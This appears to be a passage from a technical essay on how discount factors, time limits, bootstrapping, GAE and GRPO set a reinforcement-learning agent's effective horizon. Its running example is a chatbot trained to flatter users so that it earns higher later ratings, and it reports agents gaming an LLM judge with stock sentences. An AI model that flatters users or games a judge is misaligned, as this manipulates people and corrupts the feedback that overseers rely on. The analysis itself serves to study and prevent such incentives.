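Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) tested this effect in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* and regarded it as an advantage. They wanted agents to perform well indefinitely, even though training resets them every few seconds to give them varied experience. Their method, *partial-episode bootstrapping*, adds the critic's estimate of the final state's value whenever a time limit interrupts an episode.

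In the simplest test, an agent moves around a grid with a goal in one corner that gives a reward of 50 and a goal in the opposite corner that gives 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and each episode lasts at most three steps. With bootstrapping at the time limit, the agent learned to head for the 50-reward goal from everywhere, including places more than three steps away from it.

They also changed PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy) so that it bootstraps at time limits. A simulated one-legged robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball pushes a cube to a target, and then a new target appears elsewhere. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually just enough to reach one target. In 1,000-step tests, the bootstrapping agent reached far more targets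 than standard PPO, which treated each time limit as a real end.

These tasks involve no people, but they show that an agent can learn behaviour that brings reward thousands of steps past the end of the longest episode in its training data. The update works the same way whether that later reward comes from hopping or from a user's changed opinion.

### Critics that cannot see the time remaining

Treating the end of an episode as termination removes later value from the last turn. Later value may still affect earlier turns if the critic's input doesn't include the time remaining. The critic then receives the same input for an ordinary user with nine turns left as for one with none, so it learns one average value for both.

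Pardo and colleagues show this in the same grid, now with the time limit treated as termination. An agent without a clock learns a value of 49 for the cell next to the larger goal. From cells further away, it bootstraps in two thirds of its updates, because one step in three is the last. With their discount factor of 0.99, the cell two moves from the goal therefore gets

$$-1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.99 \times 49 \approx 31.3$$

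The same rule gives 19.7 at three moves and 12.0 at four. The value at four moves should be zero, since the goal is out of reach and the best choice is to stay put. Instead, the agent heads for the nearest goal even when it doesn't have time to reach it. Pardo and colleagues call this a "leakage" of values. Methods that add up complete observed returns avoid it, but without a clock they can also fail to learn the best policy.

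The same error can make a chatbot flatter. Take conversations of exactly two turns with $\gamma = 0.7$. Flattery in the first turn shouldn't pay, because with one later turn it needs a discount factor above 0.8. Let the critic meet each kind of user equally often in both turns. Its value for an ordinary user then settles where

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.0 + 0.7\,V)$$

which gives 1.54, and its value for a won-over user settles at 2.31. The correct values after the first turn are 1.0 and 1.5.

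| First-turn target | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critic with the time remaining | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| Critic without it | 2.08 | 2.22 |

The remedy is a *time-aware* critic, which takes the time remaining as an input and learns a separate value for each stage of the episode. Pardo and colleagues added this input to PPO on 19 simulated control tasks and report significantly better performance and stability. On a pendulum-balancing task, the time-aware critic learned values that fell towards the end of the episode, while the standard critic predicted nearly the same return throughout.

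Time-awareness keeps the horizon inside the nominal episode, but it also changes what the agent does near the end. The time-aware hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit and fall over, because falling after the limit carried no penalty. As in any fixed episode, the chatbot would still have an incentive to flatter before the last turn.

A time-aware critic can also handle recordings that stop early. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024), the critic $V(s, t)$ predicts only the rewards of the remaining $T - t$ steps, and the algorithm bootstraps from it after short segments of data. If a developer cuts a ten-turn conversation after turn 5 to save memory, the critic adds only the expected ratings of turns 6 to 10. Bootstrapping at a cut therefore lengthens the horizon only if the estimate covers turns beyond the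 designers' limit.

### What current software does at a time limit

For years, common software made it easy to confuse the two kinds of ending. Gym, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments, reported the end of an episode with a single signal, "done". Many programs then set the next state's value to zero whether the task had finished or time had run out. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference correctly. (DQN is an algorithm that learns a value for each action.) Since version 0.26, Gym and its successor Gymnasium have returned two signals, "terminated" and "truncated".

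The current guidance, Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, marks the old target as incorrect and replaces it with

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{terminated})\,V(s')$$

It counts a time limit as termination if the limit is part of the task, in which case the agent's observations must include the time remaining. A limit imposed from outside, for instance because the task never ends, counts as truncation.

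Stable Baselines3 (2026), a library of standard algorithms, follows the same rule. It advises anyone who builds an environment to report a timeout as truncation, and the usual tool for imposing a time limit does so automatically. When a time limit interrupts an episode, the code that PPO uses (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*) multiplies the critic's value of the final state by $\gamma$ and adds the result to the last reward before storing it. In the running example, it would store 14.1 for a flattering answer that the user rated 0.6. The code also bootstraps when it has collected enough steps for an update and an episode is still under way.

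This advice suits training a robot to walk indefinitely. But a developer who wants a myopic chatbot could impose a one-turn limit with the standard tool, leave $\gamma$ at 0.9, and get a system trained on value estimates for an endless conversation. To keep the episode to one turn, the developer would have to report the end of each turn as termination or set $\gamma$ to zero. For algorithms that learn from stored experience, the library also has an option that restores its older treatment of timeouts. A developer who corrects the handling of time limits in old code may lengthen the effective horizon without changing the reward or the discount factor.

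### Values that cross from one session to the next

Some recommender systems deliberately carry value past the end of a session. In *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021) estimate the value of the user's state from the logs of an existing recommender, and add it to the new system's reward at the end of each session as a "termination bonus". The usual session-based approach has no such bonus because it treats each visit as a separate episode, which assumes that today's recommendations don't affect who comes back tomorrow or what they come for. If the bonus is always zero, the algorithm becomes ordinary session-based learning. They also point out that if the bonus were the exact value under the best long-term policy, even a one-step learner would recover that policy. In tests on four tasks, including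 a medical one, the method could outperform both session-based and one-step learners.

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a recommender deployed in the video app Kuaishou. They trained a critic to predict how long users stay away between visits, and the recommender tries to minimise that time. The discount factor is 1 between requests in the same session and $\gamma$ at the session's last request, so value from later sessions is reduced but still counted.

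In a simulator built from user logs, training with $\gamma = 0$ counted only the absence after the current session, and users returned after 2.001 days on average. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the average fell to 1.961 days, and the share of users who returned the next day rose from 59.6% to 60.1%. The differences are small, but they show that the critic learned some of the effect of one session on later ones.

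In the live app, the best value was 0.95. After about 100 days, the complete system had increased how often people opened the app by 0.45% compared with the previous method. That comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because the new system differed in several other ways. The measure also doesn't show whether users return because the videos are good or because they have developed a habit they would rather not have.

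A critic can connect sessions like this only if its input carries information about the user between them. At Kuaishou that input includes the user's profile, general statistics, and reactions to the videos from the previous three requests. A chatbot's lasting memory can provide the same kind of link. If a critic's input included a note that a user responds well to praise, its value estimate for that user could be higher at the start of every new conversation. *Memory-R2* (2026) trains language-model agents to manage memory over many sessions, where the worth of a stored note only becomes clear in later performance, but it assigns credit by comparing groups of attempts.

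Designers can also write a horizon that spans episodes into the training objective. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) uses one discount factor within an episode and another across episodes, so an agent gets credit for exploring early if this helps it in later episodes.

### Average-reward methods

*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also treats a discount factor of 1 as standard for language models. This causes no problem within one reply, because the reply ends. In an endless conversation, though, the update for a won-over user becomes $V \leftarrow 1.5 + V$, so the estimate grows without limit.

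Average-reward methods avoid this by valuing each reward relative to the long-run average $\bar r$. In *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the value of a state under a policy satisfies

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r - \bar r + V(s')\,]$$

so no discount factor is left to shorten the horizon. Suppose that after each turn, a won-over user has a 10% chance of becoming ordinary again. While the chatbot answers plainly, its long-run average is 1.0. Setting an ordinary user's value to 0, a won-over user is worth

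$$V = (1.5 - 1.0) + 0.9\,V = 5$$

The 0.9 here is the probability that the influence lasts another turn. A plain answer to an ordinary user scores $1.0 - 1.0 + 0 = 0$, while flattery scores $0.6 - 1.0 + 5 = 4.6$. The 5 arises because the method counts the extra 0.5 in full for each of the ten turns the influence lasts on average. A chatbot that flattered the user again after each recovery would average about 1.42 per turn.

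Most developers can get the incentives of an average-reward method without explicitly choosing one. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) evaluates agents by average reward but trains them with ordinary discounted algorithms, because a discount factor close to 1 gives approximately the same solution. Learning the average reward directly can be unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) finds that, in neural networks, one standard way of computing the temporal-difference error makes the estimate of $\bar r$ worse and training less stable.

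### Value functions that stop at a chosen turn

It is possible to bootstrap without passing a set limit. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single critic with a series $V^1, V^2, \dots, V^H$, in which $V^h$ predicts the rewards of the next $h$ steps only. The target for each is

$$y^h = r + \gamma V^{h-1}(s')$$

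with $V^0 = 0$ for every state. An ordinary critic can reach 15 from one-turn recordings because its target contains the same function that the update changes. Here each function depends only on the one below it, and the series ends in a known zero. A reward more than $H$ turns away has no path to the present reply, however many updates the algorithm makes.

With $H = 1$, the last-turn targets are 1.0 for a plain answer and 0.6 for flattery, even if training treats the recording as truncated. With $H = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the targets are 1.90 for the plain answer and 1.95 for flattery. The window of $H$ turns moves with the conversation, as a planning depth does, whereas a time-aware critic's window shrinks as the conversation nears its end.

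De Asis and colleagues developed the method to stabilize training. When a neural network bootstraps from its own estimates on data gathered by a different policy, errors can compound until the values diverge. In a seven-state problem designed to cause this, their method converged with a horizon of 100. In a simulated moon landing with $H = 64$, it improved more steadily than DQN, which diverged immediately at $\gamma = 1$. *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) explains mathematically why fixed horizons don't need discounting. Each bootstrapping step lowers the horizon index by one, so the recursion ends after $H$ steps.

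A short horizon can also improve performance. De Asis and colleagues built a maze in which a random move replaced the agent's chosen one 75% of the time, so even the best policy needed about 62 steps on average. Looking 16 steps ahead worked considerably better than looking 32 or 48, though 8 was too few. Discount factors chosen to match those horizons all gave similar results, perhaps because discounting still includes some of the noise from distant steps.

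The agent must learn $H$ value functions instead of one. De Asis and colleagues made this more efficient by letting the horizons share most of a neural network. Skipping intermediate horizons is even more efficient when the policy is fixed, but it is hard to extend to learning a better policy, because the algorithm needs to know the best action at each horizon.

A developer can find the expected reward at a single future turn by subtracting the prediction for one horizon from the prediction for the next. For flattery, the two-turn value is 1.95 and the one-turn value is 0.6, so the discounted rating from the following turn is 1.35. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) uses fixed-horizon learning to explain an agent's actions. The same subtraction could show that most of a reply's estimated value comes from what the user will say afterwards.

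### When bootstrapping creates no incentive to influence

Value estimates can make training favour flattery only if they are higher after flattery than after a plain answer. Suppose training treats every turn as truncated, but the critic cannot distinguish won-over users from ordinary ones and values both at 12. The targets are 11.8 for a plain answer and 11.4 for flattery, so the plain answer keeps its lead of 0.4. It also keeps its lead if the next recorded state belongs to a new user whom the reply could not have affected. This protection is weak in a real conversation, because the user's next message usually contains clues to their mood.

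Value from beyond the episode doesn't enter the targets either if every episode is one turn long and training treats its end as termination. Each target is then an observed rating, and the critic doesn't need to track the time remaining because it is always zero. A critic that only estimates, before the chatbot replies, how much reward to expect is also harmless. The algorithm subtracts the same number whether the chatbot answers plainly or flatters, so the comparison between the two replies doesn't change.

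Cutting a reply short during training does not necessarily lengthen the horizon across turns either. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) trains language models on unfinished replies and uses a value estimate in place of the missing part. If the critic has learned only from rewards for single replies, that estimate covers the rest of the reply but no later turns.

Missing data does not reliably stop a critic from carrying reward past the end of an episode. If no recording begins with a won-over user, a critic that stores a separate number for each state leaves that state's value where it was initialised. But a neural network generalises, so it may still give that state a high value because the user's message resembles those of other users who went on to give high ratings.

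## Advantage estimation and the length of a reply

A critic affects what a system learns by changing the estimated advantage of each action. The usual estimate depends on the discount factor $\gamma$ and a second parameter, $\lambda$. Language-model training often applies both once per token (a word or part of a word) instead of once per turn. A discount factor of 0.99 can then mean a long horizon or almost none, depending on the length of the replies.

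### From one-step errors to an advantage

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy from then on. The advantage is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Each update changes the probability of the chosen action in proportion to its advantage, so actions that do better than the policy's average become more likely. Using the previous section's values for the flattering chatbot at $\gamma = 0.9$, a plain answer has an advantage of $10 - 10 = 0$ and flattery has an advantage of $14.1 - 10 = 4.1$.

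In practice the algorithm has to estimate the advantage from recorded ratings and the critic. The simplest estimate is the one-step error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which contains one observed reward. Adding the next error, discounted once, gives

$$\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_t)$$

The two terms in $V(s_{t+1})$ cancel, so a sum of $k$ errors contains $k$ observed rewards followed by one value estimate for everything after them. A larger $k$ makes the estimate noisier but less dependent on the critic.

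Instead of choosing one $k$, Schulman and colleagues average over all of them, giving the $k$-step estimate the weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $k > l$, and those weights add up to $\lambda^l$. The average is then

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

This is *generalised advantage estimation*, or GAE. It reduces to the one-step error at $\lambda = 0$ and to the observed discounted return minus $V(s_t)$ at $\lambda = 1$.

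### Lambda chooses the route, gamma the weight

With an accurate critic, $\lambda$ does not act as a second discount factor, even though the formula multiplies it by $\gamma$. A reward $l$ steps ahead enters the estimate directly with weight $\gamma^l\lambda^l$, and also indirectly, because the critic's estimates for the states in between include it. These indirect contributions add up to $\gamma^l(1-\lambda^l)$, so the total weight is $\gamma^l$ for any value of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, 60% of the weight on a rating ten turns away is direct and 40% comes through the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, all of it comes through the critic.

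An inaccurate critic changes this. Suppose the chatbot flatters an ordinary user once and answers plainly afterwards, and its critic assigns every user a value of 10, whether or not they have been won over. The first error is $0.6 + 9 - 10 = -0.4$, and each later one is $1.5 + 9 - 10 = 0.5$.

| $\lambda$ | Advantage of flattery, accurate critic | Critic that values every user at 10 |
|---|---|---|
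| 0 | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 4.1 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

A plain answer has an advantage of 0 throughout. With the inaccurate critic, training reinforces flattery only if $\gamma\lambda$ exceeds 4/9, the same threshold that applied to $\gamma$ alone. A low $\lambda$ can therefore shorten the effective horizon, but only for effects that the critic has not learned. A more accurate critic would remove this protection against flattery even if $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ stayed the same.

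Schulman and colleagues explain the case of an accurate critic with a response function, which is the change that an action makes to the expected reward at each later step. For flattery, the response is −0.4 in the same turn and 0.5 in every following turn. An accurate critic makes this response immediate, so the whole gain of 4.1 appears in the first error and the later errors average zero. Cutting off later errors then removes noise without losing any of the effect, which was the purpose of the method. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, errors fade over about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda) = 17$ steps, but the rewards that the critic predicts still fade over 100.

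A $\gamma$ below 1 biases the estimate of the undiscounted gradient even if the critic is perfect, whereas a $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only if the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues think this is why their best values of $\lambda$ were lower than those of $\gamma$. On their robot tasks, $\lambda = 0$ introduced too much bias and performed poorly, and values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually did best.

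If $\gamma = 0$, every term after the first is zero, and the advantage estimate is $r_t - V(s_t)$ for any $\lambda$. With an ordinary user, the critic's value estimate is 1.0, so flattery has an advantage of −0.4.

### When a step is a token

So far, we have counted each turn as one step. Many training programs instead treat each token in a language model's reply as a separate action and assign the rating to the last one. If replies are 500 tokens long, the next turn's rating comes 500 steps after this one's, so it gets $\gamma^{500}$ times as much weight.

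| $\gamma$ per token | Equivalent $\gamma$ per turn | Flattery raises the return in a long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.007 | No |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 0.9999 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Yes |

The threshold of 4/9 per turn corresponds to about 0.9984 per token. For replies of 100 tokens it is about 0.992. At a per-token factor of 0.995, training would favour flattery in a chatbot that writes short replies but not in one that writes long ones, even if users rated both the same way. Programs also differ in whether they count the user's words as steps. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that act on images, and in its basic method the calculation skips from the last token of one reply to the first token of the next, so the text in between adds no delay.

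Developers have a reason to choose $\gamma = 1$ even for single replies, because at 0.99 the first token of a 500-token reply would get less than 1% of the credit from that reply's rating. A factor of 1 is standard and does no harm while each training sequence ends with the reply. But if developers put whole conversations into one sequence and keep $\gamma = 1$, the tokens in each reply also get full credit for every later rating.

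Such a system has the equivalent of a one-turn horizon when the per-token factor is 1 within the reply and no reward or value estimate from after the reply is included. Setting the factor to 0 would not achieve this, because only the last token would then receive any credit for the rating.

The usual per-token $\lambda$ of 0.95 has a much stronger effect than the same value per turn. Its weight falls to 0.006 after 100 tokens and to less than one part in a hundred billion after 500. Almost no later rating reaches an earlier reply directly, so nearly all the credit depends on the critic's estimates. Take a ten-turn conversation with $\gamma = 1$, in which plain answers earn 10 and flattery in the first turn leads to 14.1. An accurate critic raises its estimate by 4.1 at the word where the reply turns flattering. That word gets a positive advantage before the reply is finished or the user has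 rated anything. If the critic failed to predict the change in the user's ratings, later ratings would exceed its estimates by 0.5, but too far away to matter, and the plain answer would still have the higher advantage.

### Making lambda depend on length

The weakness of a fixed $\lambda$ also shows up inside a single long reply, which is the case that Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) set out to fix in *VAPO*, a method for training models to reason. Their model works through competition mathematics problems at length and earns a reward only at the end. They let the critic learn with $\lambda = 1$, so that it trains on the complete observed return, and use a smaller value only for the policy. For a reply of $l$ tokens, the policy's value is

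$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives $\lambda = 0.96$ for a 500-token reply and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. The weights $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots$ then sum to 5% of the reply's length, so the window grows with the reply instead of staying at about 20 tokens. At every length, the final reward's direct weight on the first token is only about $e^{-20}$, or two parts in a billion, so credit for the opening of the reply still depends on the critic.

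Yue and colleagues then removed the changes one at a time. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the complete method averaged 60% correct. The score fell to 33% without the separate $\lambda$ for the critic, to 45% without the length-dependent formula, and to 11% without the critic's initial training on complete returns. The critic started as a copy of a reward model, which tends to give unfinished text a low score and so makes a poor value function. These results cover one model on one kind of problem, but they show how much long-range credit depends on the critic's training. If a developer makes these changes to improve reasoning and the same program later trains on conversations, the critic will also be better at assigning credit across turns.

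### Separate settings for tokens and turns

Wang and colleagues use separate GAE parameters for turns and tokens. Their two-level version of GAE first computes an advantage for each turn, treating whole turns as steps and using $\gamma_{\text{turn}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{turn}}$. In each turn, it subtracts the critic's value estimate at the end of that turn's reply. The algorithm then adds the turn's advantage to that of the reply's last token and works backwards through the reply with $\gamma_{\text{token}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{token}}$. Wang and colleagues set $\gamma_{\text{token}}$ to 1, so the length of a reply no longer affects how heavily a later turn counts.

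In principle, this makes a myopic chatbot easy to specify, with $\gamma_{\text{turn}} = 0$ and $\gamma_{\text{token}} = 1$. But the token-level calculation also uses the critic. If a developer sets $\gamma_{\text{turn}}$ to 0 but keeps a critic that has learned to predict ratings over whole conversations, the critic's estimate still jumps by 4.1 at the flattering word. The turn-level advantage corrects for this only at the end of the reply. If the word comes 300 tokens before the end and $\lambda_{\text{token}}$ is 0.95, hardly any of the correction reaches the word. With $\lambda_{\text{token}} = 1$, the critic's estimates cancel exactly, leaving the turn's own rating minus a baseline. At lower values, the critic has to learn from single-turn returns for the chatbot to be myopic.

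In experiments with a small model on puzzles and navigation tasks of two to four turns, two-level estimation had uneven effects. Adding it to ordinary training raised the success rate on one task from 0.39 to 0.62 but did not change the rate of 0.43 on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It also made reward hacking more pronounced. A language model judged the agents' descriptions of what they saw, and some agents learned stock sentences that the judge accepted in almost any situation. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the better credit assignment, which helps agents learn faster what the judge rewards. Better credit assignment could also help a chatbot learn to flatter its users faster if they reward flattery.

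### The objective in the textbook and the update in the code

Textbooks often define the goal as the discounted return from the start of an episode. The gradient of that objective is

$$\nabla J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Discounting appears twice here. $Q_\gamma$ discounts the rewards that follow each action, and the outer factor $\gamma^t$ gives less weight to later actions. Most implementations leave out the outer factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. None applied the factor, and only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned leaving it out. Two of the papers misstated which gradient their update followed.

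Leaving this factor out greatly changes how a chatbot learns from its later replies. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the textbook formula would multiply the update for the fiftieth reply by 0.006, so training would hardly affect the chatbot's behavior late in a conversation. The implemented update gives the fiftieth reply full weight and credits it with the ratings that follow over its own horizon of ten turns. At $\gamma = 0$, the textbook objective contains only the first rating, so it would train only the first reply. Myopic training, which trains every reply on its own rating, therefore requires leaving the factor out.

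Nota and Thomas also prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, an agent has to make two correct choices in a row to earn a reward of 1. If it makes them with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the undiscounted return is $p_1p_2$ and the discounted return is $\gamma p_1p_2$. The gradient of the undiscounted return weights both choices by 1, and the gradient of the discounted return weights both by $\gamma$. The implemented update weights the first choice by $\gamma$ and the second by 1. A smooth function's two mixed second derivatives must be equal, but the ones implied by this update differ in proportion to $1-\gamma$, so the update is not the gradient of any smooth objective.

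The second example uses $\gamma = 0$ and an agent that must follow the same policy in every state. Action A earns 1 in the first state and −2 in the second, where it also leads to a later reward of 100. Action B earns −1 in the first state and 2 in the second, where it also leads to a later loss of 100. The update towards B in the second state is twice as strong as the update towards A in the first, so the agent learns always to choose B. This is the worst policy both by total return and by the reward of the first step. The update ignores the later reward and loss, so this isn't horizon leakage. The example shows what a myopic system can lose when it cannot tell its situations apart, which often happens with neural networks.

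The theorem covers the expected update over complete episodes under the current policy. Nota and Thomas note that it doesn't rule out a gradient for the temporary objective that PPO optimises on each fixed batch of data. The mismatch disappears at $\gamma = 1$ and in episodes of one step, so it matters less for language models trained with a discount factor of 1 than for systems that use 0.9 per turn.

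### Reading a horizon off a configuration file

Published settings for language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 vary widely, and the discount factor alone seldom gives the horizon.

*EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on simulated household and science tasks that can take more than 30 turns. Only the last turn earns a reward, and because $\gamma = 1$, that reward counts in full for the first action. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents that can use tools up to 60 times before they answer. It uses a discount factor of 0.8 and a look-ahead of three turns to measure how much each search makes the correct answer easier to predict. But it also adds an undiscounted score for the final answer to the advantage of every tool-using turn, so the horizon is the whole task rather than the roughly five turns that 0.8 alone would imply.

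| Work | Training task | Discount factor | Furthest reward that can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | One long reply | 1 per token | End of the reply |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 to 4 turns | 1 per token, separate factor per turn | End of the task, if the turn factor is above 0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Over 30 turns | 1 | End of the task |
| Tao and colleagues | Up to 60 tool uses | 0.8 per turn over three turns | End of the task, through the undiscounted score |

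None of these systems learns from users' ratings, so they show how developers set the parameters but not whether those settings lead the systems to influence people. The search agents' accuracy on a search benchmark was 30.0% without look-ahead, up to 35.6% with moderate settings, and 28.9% with the longest setting tested, though each figure comes from a single training run.

To work out the horizon, a reader needs to know whether a step is a token or a turn, how long replies are, and where each training sequence ends. The reader also needs to know whether training adds a value estimate there, as it does under truncation, and what returns the critic learned from. For example, two developers could both report $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ per token. If one trains on single replies that end in termination, the chatbot gains nothing from winning users over, but if the other trains on ten-turn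 conversations with a good critic, flattery in the first turn has an advantage of 4.1.

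## How multi-turn training credits one reply for later ones

When developers train a chatbot on whole conversations, they have to decide how much of the conversation's reward each reply gets. One popular method gives every reply the result of the whole conversation, so a later rating can count toward earlier replies. Its settings include neither a critic nor a discount factor.

### From comparing replies to comparing conversations

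In standard training on human feedback, a rater picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, had a judge compare two complete conversations instead. They argue that raters often can't tell how good a reply is until they see what follows. A chatbot that asks for more details may look less helpful than one that answers at once, until the user supplies the details and gets a much better answer. A seller's high opening price may look like a mistake but turn out to be part of a good bargaining strategy. Shani and colleagues say that training for such cases requires "planning ahead instead of myopic reward maximization", and they describe the single-turn approach as myopic.

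In their method, the value of reply $y_h$ in turn $h$ depends on how the conversation ends. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, it is

$$Q(x_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathcal{P}(x_{H+1} \succ \pi') \mid x_h, y_h\,]$$

where $x_h$ is the conversation so far, $x_{H+1}$ is the finished conversation, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the probability that the judge prefers it to one produced by a comparison policy $\pi'$. The formula has no discount factor, so the judgment counts as much for the first reply as for the last.

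The team tested the method on a simulated teacher helping a simulated student learn a topic. A language model judged the conversations by written principles of effective learning, and the multi-turn methods clearly beat the single-turn ones. In a second test, the agent was a car dealer trying to get the highest price from a simulated buyer, and the method did as well as training directly on the price. The dealer's stated task is to influence the buyer, and the buyer's later agreement reinforces the dealer's opening lines.

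### What the first reply earns under each scheme

Suppose that the flattering chatbot has conversations of exactly three turns. It either answers plainly throughout and gets ratings of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, or flatters once at the start and gets 0.6, 1.5 and 1.5. The reward that training assigns to the first reply depends on the crediting scheme:

| Reward credited to the first reply | Flattery | Plain answer |
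|---|---|---|
| Its own turn's rating | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Discounted reward-to-go, $\gamma = 0.4$ | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| Discounted reward-to-go, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 2.76 | 2.44 |
| Undiscounted total | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Last turn's rating only | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The *reward-to-go* of a reply is the return from its own turn onwards. For the first reply at $\gamma = 1$, this is the total for the whole conversation. If training instead gives every reply that total, the third reply also gets credit for the ratings in turns 1 and 2, which it could not have affected.

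Rewarding only the last turn leaves out the 0.6 rating, the only one that counts against flattery. Discounting can't correct this, because the first reply gets $1.5\gamma^2$ for flattery and $1.0\gamma^2$ for a plain answer, so the reward for flattery is 50% higher at every discount factor above zero. The threshold of about 0.525 for a three-turn conversation applies only if training also counts the early ratings. A developer who collects one satisfaction score at the end of each conversation therefore can't rely on a low discount factor to protect users.

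### Group comparison without a critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, replaces the critic with a comparison between several attempts at the same task. For each starting prompt, the model produces a group of $G$ conversations, and each conversation $i$ receives one score $R_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

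Every token the model wrote in conversation $i$ gets this advantage, whichever turn it belongs to. Training then raises the probability of the model's tokens in conversations that scored above average and lowers it in those that scored below average.

In a hypothetical group of four three-turn conversations, the chatbot flatters the user in the first turn of two and answers plainly in the first turn of the other two. The conversations that open with flattery total 3.6 each and the others 3.0, giving a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The flattering first replies therefore get an advantage of +1 and the plain ones −1. If training compared only the first-turn ratings, which have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the signs would be reversed.

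Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. If flattery raised the total only from 3.000 to 3.004 and nothing else varied, the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Real ratings vary for many other reasons, which increases the standard deviation and shrinks the effect of such a small gain.

The replies in turns 2 and 3 get the same +1 or −1, even though they were plain in all four conversations. These errors largely cancel over many groups, because a later reply can't change a rating the user has already given. The credit for flattery in the first turn remains, because the flattery caused the higher total.

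Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, point out that GRPO treats the initial prompt as the state and everything the model does afterwards as a single action. Formally, each task then has only one step, as in training on single replies, so there is no later step to discount and no value estimate to add. But the effective horizon is the whole conversation, because the "action" includes every turn. Even if the designers think of each turn as an episode, training credits the first turn with reward from the last, without anyone having set a horizon.

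Sharing one final result across turns also makes credit imprecise. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines models that solve problems by calling tools over several turns. A tool call that works gets positive credit if the final answer is right, but negative credit if a later mistake makes the answer wrong. When a small model was trained on mathematics, its accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a model without tools, while a growing share of its tool calls failed.

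The analysis traces part of this decline to failed calls. The model tends to retry after a failed call, so unsuccessful attempts contain more tool calls, all of which get negative credit. A proof shows that total credit for tool calls in a group is negative whenever wrong attempts contain more tool tokens per turn than correct ones, even if most attempts are correct. Correcting the imbalance and making two other changes raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 4.61 percentage points for a small model and 3.61 for a larger one.

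### Why developers want credit across turns

An agent that looks only at the current step performs badly on many tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for training agents that search the web and write reports. One alternative to reinforcement learning is to train the model to prefer the better of two possible next steps. Li and colleagues call the resulting credit "inherently myopic". It reflects which step looks better at the time, but it can't be used to trace a wrong conclusion back to a poor search ten steps earlier.

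Baronio and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their model for writing GPU programs. A correct program scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect one scored 0. When the model had only one attempt per task, its reward stopped rising after about 50 training steps. Many programs needed only one small fix to work but still scored 0, and the model avoided risky ideas that might have made a program faster.

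They then gave the model several attempts per task, with test results after each, and tried different ways of assigning credit. Crediting each attempt with only its own score failed to reward poor early programs that led to fast ones later. Giving every attempt the best score of the series ignored how much each had contributed. As a compromise, they credited each attempt with a discounted sum of its own score and the later ones.

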